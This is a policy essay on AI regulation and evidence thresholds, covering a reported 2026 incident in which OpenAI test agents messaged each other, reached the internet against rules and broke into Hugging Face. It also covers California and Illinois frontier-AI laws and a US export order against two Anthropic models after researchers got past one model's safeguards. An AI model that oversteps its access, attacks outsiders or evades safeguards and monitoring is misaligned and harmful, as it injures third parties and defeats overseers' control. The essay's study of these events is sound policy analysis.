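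By the same reasoning, an estimate of the risk of extinction should rise much less, because the attack was nearly as likely in a future where people keep control of AI as in one where they lose it. If its probability was 60 per cent in futures that end in extinction and 50 per cent in the others, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would rise to about 0.46 per cent. Someone who thinks controllable AI would hardly ever carry out such an attack should raise the estimate much further. People disagreed before July about how likely controllable AI was to do so, and the attack does not settle that disagreement.

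The agents were also working without many of the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the normal ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. This limits what the attack shows about released products, but safeguards on those products do little to protect outsiders while a company keeps testing models with reduced safeguards. In a Lawfare discussion, a law professor named Frazier compared the evaluation to crash-testing a car. The comparison fits the purpose of the test, but a crash test doesn't normally injure people outside the test site. A law that requires more evaluations of dangerous abilities, which looked like a mild measure in the case of biology, should therefore also require developers to contain those evaluations.

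The attack fits the definition of a near miss reasonably well, whether or not it would have met a trigger in any existing law. It did limited damage, but the agents gained enough access to have done far more if they had been trying to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages meant. This gives premise 4 some support, because the behaviour appeared before it harmed outsiders. However, only OpenAI could see it, so a government waiting for visible harm would have gained nothing from those six weeks.

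### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack and extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to more training and testing. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

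The September incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI published these changes. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese article on OpenAI's November safety policy. In that policy, OpenAI accepts that isolating a capable model is not enough to control it. It now trains frontier models off the live internet, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

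A fast stop helps only if someone knows it is needed, and in July OpenAI took eight days to notice anything after the attack began. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved its detection of these particular behaviours after studying the attack, so catching them in old records is easier than catching something new. METR and Redwood did not check the claim, because their investigation did not cover how well safeguards work.

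Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The pauses provide some evidence about premise 5, the burden of coercion. OpenAI stopped work on its best models twice without waiting for a disaster, so it evidently thought that it could bear a short halt and that a near miss was reason enough for one. It also says that it lost ground to competitors by stopping, and it uses that loss to argue for common standards in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A halt that applied to every developer would remove some of this disadvantage. But these pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, so they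 provide little evidence about the burden of a long halt that officials control.

### Different conclusions from the same events

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last one. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, had the most obvious reason to want new rules, but Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* that he argued existing computer crime laws are probably sufficient. One difficulty with his position is liability. The legal commentary on Mondaq finds that a victim's duty to report a break-in has not changed, but that it is much less clear who is responsible for an agent's acts when no human attacker gave the order.

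OpenAI itself asked for more regulation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A month later, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the attack as a reason for governments to impose security requirements on the whole industry. These proposals may be sincere, but a large company can meet such requirements more easily than a small rival.

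Other people blame the company more than the technology. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many observers saw OpenAI's talk of an "unprecedented" incident as an attempt to shift responsibility from its executives and engineers to its AI. The missed warnings in May and the unmonitored evaluation support this view. If poor management was the main cause, the attack is weaker evidence about how future models will behave, but stronger evidence that developers will not always contain their current models. A regulator could act on the evidence about containment without taking a view on extinction.

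How much anyone can conclude depends on who controls the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information from the report. They say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say that the danger of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their editorial decisions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that trace such incidents to their causes, including particular training runs, and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months.

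In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they do not give outsiders the same access as employees, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Under their agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A finding whose evidence stays secret would not meet premise 2, however competent the assessor. A government could fix this by requiring audits that give its own inspectors access.

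## California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would have required AI developers to hire independent auditors and let a court block the release of a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Both bills bear on premise 2, that only evidence others can check justifies coercion, because lawmakers had to decide what counts as evidence and who must supply it.

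### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) for the largest AI models. It defines a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million to train. A new version of a covered model also counts if the extra training takes at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and costs more than $10 million. A state agency could change the calculation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

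The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm" that a model causes or materially enables. The definition covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and computer attacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The legislature put no number on mass casualties, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Damage of $500 million is far short of extinction, so an official could apply this definition without estimating the risk of extinction.

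Under the vetoed bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything except training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including some near misses.

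An early draft of the bill placed a heavier burden of proof on developers than the final text did. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer seeking a "positive safety determination" had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. OSHA had placed a similar burden on employers in its 1978 benzene rule. The final text required only reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would have had to prove that a model was safe.

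The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, had no such condition. The bill therefore combined the two views, because it required harm or an imminent threat for the largest fines but let a judge block a release because of an estimated risk.

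### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on a large system's most basic functions without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

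Newsom's other objection was that the bill lacked evidence, and he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring how models' abilities are changing and projecting where the trend leads. Such a projection is still an extrapolated estimate, although it starts from measurements that others can repeat. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His position is therefore close to premise 2 but incompatible with the observed-harm rule.

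The veto message did not meet its own standard very well, because Newsom's warning about small models was a prediction, and he gave no example of a small model that had proved as dangerous as a large one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Under premise 2, however, the reputation of the people behind a bill is not enough, because others need to be able to check their reasons.

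SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, because its test records, audits and incident reports would have shown officials how the models were changing. His veto blocked these requirements along with the ban on risky releases, although the case for requiring records, audits and reports did not depend on already knowing how dangerous the models were.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

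Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and 16 other researchers want governments to tie AI policy to evidence and to design policies that produce more of it. In a 2024 article, they wrote that the risks used to justify a "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress went further. They urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties, an argument close to the observed-harm rule.

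Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a demand for strong evidence favours dangers that are easy to study. Researchers can measure whether a model produces insults much more easily than they can measure its eventual effect on society, and a danger without precedent leaves no record until it occurs. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The example is weaker than it looks, because the engineers' mistake was to read too much into a small amount of evidence, rather than to demand too much evidence. A shuttle that fails once in ten flights still has a 39 per cent chance of completing nine in a row, so the record should have given them little reassurance.

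The reply's stronger point is that developers control the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later order them to hand over the documents. If a government waits for evidence that developers have good reason not to record, it may wait indefinitely. A duty to keep records, like Mill's register of poison sales, avoids this problem.

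Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures, including registering models, documenting security and reporting incidents. When they wrote in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

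The two groups of researchers hardly disagree about process regulation. They still disagree about how much evidence a severe measure requires, and Casper and colleagues have a good point here. The 2024 article called for milestones such as a list of risks and a list of possible policies, but did not specify what would count as reaching them. If nobody can tell when a standard of evidence has been met, opponents of regulation can always ask for more. Premise 2 is reasonable only if its supporters state beforehand what evidence would satisfy them.

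Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 authors had links to AI businesses that the article did not list. Those links are a reason to examine the article's argument more carefully, but they do not refute it.

### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues place remarks about AI regulation beside similar remarks about tobacco and fossil fuels, and invite the reader to guess which is which. In 1965, for instance, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action without reasonably positive evidence. The remarks are strikingly similar, but whether each one was true depends on the evidence that existed when it was made.

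*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, recounts the history of tobacco regulation. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a death rate 52 per cent higher than other people. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about it. The Surgeon General officially linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal regulation followed in 1966. It required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

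Tobacco is therefore a poor argument against the observed-harm rule. Researchers had already counted the deaths, so a government that applied the rule honestly could have acted in 1954, 12 years before the warning label. The companies delayed action by disputing harm that had already occurred. Lofgren, by contrast, correctly described the record when she wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence of mass casualties from AI. The tobacco case does support the conclusion that a government should not rely on a company to report the dangers of its own product.

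The history of fossil fuels is a closer parallel, because much of the harm was still in the future. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Bommasani and colleagues write that researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted the course of global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. This counts against premise 3, since the companies' evidence was good even though it was entirely extrapolated. But climate scientists knew the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat, and could test their models against temperature records. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no such theory behind them.

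Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, and point out that many have voluntarily published safety plans. Motives may matter less than the fact that only the developer can see the evidence. A person could support a rule that would have made OpenAI report the warning signs it saw before the attack on Hugging Face without suspecting its staff of a cover-up.

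### Evidence other than observed harm

Bommasani and colleagues count more than observed harm as evidence. They also accept historical comparisons, computer simulations and adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to make a system fail. For example, they note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That prediction depends on well-tested physics, though, and they concede that the science of evaluating AI models is still immature. They recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

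They also describe a case in which harm occurred and still did not lead to adequate action. In 1976 an article on computer security documented 339 computer crimes and explained why existing systems were hard to protect. Twelve years later a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it disabled or infected between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but policymakers left most of the underlying weaknesses in place, and these were much harder to remove by the time the internet became a commercial network. Supporters of premise 4 assume that a government will respond once it sees harm, but in this case the response did not include structural reform.

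Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill. They adopt the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early, perhaps uselessly, and waiting until it may be too late. They propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish their safety practices and test results, outside experts would check them, and the law would protect employees who report dangers. Developers would also have to report incidents after release, since testing cannot reveal every problem beforehand.

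### SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a new bill around these recommendations in July 2025, according to his announcement *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

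According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it at least once a year, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls, within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

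According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. The state can therefore demand information about harms far smaller than extinction, although the damage threshold is twice SB 1047's. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have the heaviest duties. False statements about compliance are also violations, but according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

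None of these duties allows an official to stop a model's training or release. A California State Assembly committee noted that the July version of the bill required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to keep that ability. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, much of the law requires what large companies already claimed to be doing. That keeps the added burden small and means companies can no longer quietly abandon a published promise.

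But a developer still writes its own plan, so the Attorney General has less to enforce against a company that promises little than against one that promises specific tests. Control over the wording can matter a great deal, as when Anthropic rewrote its threshold for biological weapons.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some model releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

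Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, as the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. The auditors' full reports go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets a summary with confidential material removed. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk begins in 2027, but the audits and incident reports do not start until 2028.

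| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, from 2028 |
| Report an imminent risk to life | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours, from 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes, from 2026 | No | Yes, from 2028 |
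| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | Not among its main duties |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Not among its main duties |

The Illinois audits partly meet premise 2, because someone other than the developer examines the evidence. But they test whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

### Mild coercion on weak evidence

These laws suggest that weaker evidence can justify milder coercion, especially coercion that produces better evidence. Both sides could accept that principle. A reporting duty is far less burdensome than a halt, so it is worth imposing at a much lower probability of harm.

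Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. A halt that costs $100 billion and is certain to prevent the disaster is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 10 per cent. A reporting duty that costs $10 million and has a one in twenty chance of preventing the disaster is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.02 per cent. Someone unsure whether the probability is 0.1 or 5 per cent can therefore support the reporting duty and oppose the halt. The reports may later give her reason to support the halt or to oppose it more firmly.

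The principle does not establish how much evidence is needed to justify a halt. The calculation also depends on someone acting on the reports, but SB 53 alone does not let officials order a developer to stop when they receive an alarming report.

Supporters of stronger laws make this their main complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. Those tips may be scarce, because late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). ARI also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

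If the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in late May 2026 had counted as a reportable incident under SB 53, the company would have had to tell the state within 15 days, by mid-June. That was about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could have asked questions, and OpenAI's leaders might have learned what one of their teams already knew. But SB 53 would have given the state no power to stop OpenAI from continuing the evaluation.

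Opponents of regulation worry instead that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and that compliance could be a heavy burden, as R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns. Redaction can reduce the first problem, but it also makes the evidence harder for outsiders to check. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can probably bear the burden, but lawmakers could lower that threshold later.

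Some opponents also fear that disclosure is the first step towards government control. Casper and colleagues reply that reports do not make stricter laws inevitable. They argue that if such laws follow, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. Recent history gives both sides some support. California moved from a proposed ban on risky releases to a disclosure law, but Illinois has since added audits. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that more should follow SB 53, and that California will need a stronger system for testing models.

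The reply by Casper and colleagues is persuasive as long as the information is balanced, but incident reports record only failures. If the use of AI grows tenfold and incidents grow fivefold, each use has become safer on average, yet officials will receive five times as many reports. A legislature could correct this by also requiring developers to report how much people use their models, so that officials can compare incident rates as well as counts.

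## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. This was a much stronger measure than the mild duties that states were writing into public laws at the time. The government had not announced what would trigger such an order, and it did not publish its evidence, which apparently came from tests of the models. The order therefore challenges premise 2, that only evidence others can check justifies coercion.

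### From voluntary review to shutdown

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and computer security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers and to set the score at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models qualified. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

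Trump added that nothing in this part of his order authorised a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block many hacking-related requests. It also released Mythos 5, which is less restricted, to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

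Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

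On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the list included about 100 organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

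The withdrawal came with conditions. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, so part of the restriction outlasted the formal order, under an agreement the two sides had negotiated in private.

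### The export-control power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, sends these letters to tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has fairly regularly used them to tell American firms that they need a licence to sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Secrecy makes sense in such cases because a public notice might warn the buyer.

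The letter to Anthropic relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Separate regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before.

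It is doubtful whether using an AI model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the customer receives answers but not the model. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that authority now.

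The department could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because BIS has said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The essay also finds that the second power, which concerns military intelligence in a few countries, does not match an order that covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

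The procedure had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that his bureau had sent the letter without a review by other agencies and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't require their formal approval. OSHA, by contrast, had to invite comments on its benzene rule and then defend the rule in court. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

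### What is known about the evidence

The best-documented evidence is a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of this report. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

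On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way past the safeguards. Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the company had also read a report it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic disputes how much the Amazon report proves. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tested on the exploit could write the same code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, cutting off Fable 5 could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's examples could repeat the comparison,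 and the government has published nothing that contradicts it.

The report may still have been a warning, because someone who can get past the safeguards in a minor way may later unlock much more. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find methods that defeat such safeguards broadly. On 9 June a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made substantial progress towards such a method for Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It is unclear whether American officials took this into account.

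Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos took only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". A US official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the official described the work as an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. Nobody has reported that an enemy used the model to break in.

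The classified test, if Warner described it correctly, suggests that the underlying model is dangerous when skilled people use it. The Amazon report shows that outsiders could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but not that they could reach the dangerous abilities behind them. To justify restricting Fable 5, officials needed evidence that outsiders could do both, and none has appeared in public. The Amazon report does even less to explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was never on general sale.

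No published account of the order cites actual harm. Lutnick wrote of a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and Anthropic said nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later and involved another company's models. The order was therefore precautionary, and the observed-harm rule would have forbidden it. Spying is a difficult case for that rule, though, because victims may not discover it for years, and a government that does discover it may keep it secret.

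### The government's reasons and the charge of retaliation

An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", and the administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to the concerns Amazon raised. A few hours is a short time to examine a technical report and change a product. Allowing so little time might be reasonable if officials thought an attack was imminent, but they never said so publicly.

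The worldwide ban also has a possible defence. Lutnick feared users in China and Russia, and a ban covering only those countries might have failed because users there could presumably hide behind accounts in other countries. But a ban on all foreigners is easy to evade in the same way, by using an American's account. Under the EU's standard of proportionality, a regulator would have had to explain why nothing milder would work as well. Anthropic later trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. This suggests that a milder measure was available, although Anthropic might have been slower to build the filter if the government hadn't shut its products down.

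Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic calls that label retaliation, and in March a judge temporarily blocked parts of it. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the department acted against Anthropic and not other developers.

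Some evidence goes against this suspicion. The government withdrew the controls within three weeks and soon asked Anthropic's main rival to restrict a model too. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated that request as an answer to whether the government was singling out Anthropic. That answer is only partial because the rival received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. A published standard would have made the question easier to settle, since outsiders could have checked whether officials applied it to every company.

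The shutdown also harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. At a summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned Trump that an American power to switch AI off overnight would damage American AI companies and the economies that rely on them, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. These harms support premise 5, though the order lasted less than three weeks and most of its direct effects were reversible. In that respect it was like the temporary stop that Nozick would allow while someone finds out whether a danger is real.

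### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. In early July the administration reportedly approved a wider release.

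| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected organisations | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 approved organisations | A small group of partners |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations | A small group of partners |
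| 8 July | The public | Approved US organisations | Approved for wider release |

A request is not coercion if a company can refuse it without being punished. OpenAI had reason to fear punishment for refusing, because the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. Kessler was more open about this risk in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's executive order.

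Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for official permission although no law requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 prove the voluntary programme was a licensing system from the start. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, agrees and adds that the order against Anthropic contradicted Trump's promise not to create a licence. Legally, it probably did not, because Trump promised only that his own order would not authorise a licence, and he left the agencies' existing powers alone. But a developer who read the promise on 2 June could hardly have expected the letter that arrived on 12 June.

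The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. Companies that have seen the framework may know what officials expect of them, but their customers and smaller competitors may not.

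De facto licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. It has to satisfy officials before it can release a model, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays off the market. In the benzene case, Stevens put the burden on the agency because Congress had not said otherwise. A legislature might have good reasons to place the burden on developers, as Congress did with pesticide makers. In this case, officials shifted it with a letter and a request, without a vote in Congress.

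In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It later called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. It objected to how officials had reached their decision, and to a standard so strict that no developer could release a new model if officials applied it to everyone. Kessler expects more rules on releases, but he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

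### Secret evidence and premise 2

Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not see all the evidence and did not know how much evidence the government required. Publishing the evidence would not have solved the second problem. If the Commerce Department had released the Amazon report in full, readers would still have had no rule for deciding whether it was trivial or an adequate reason for a shutdown.

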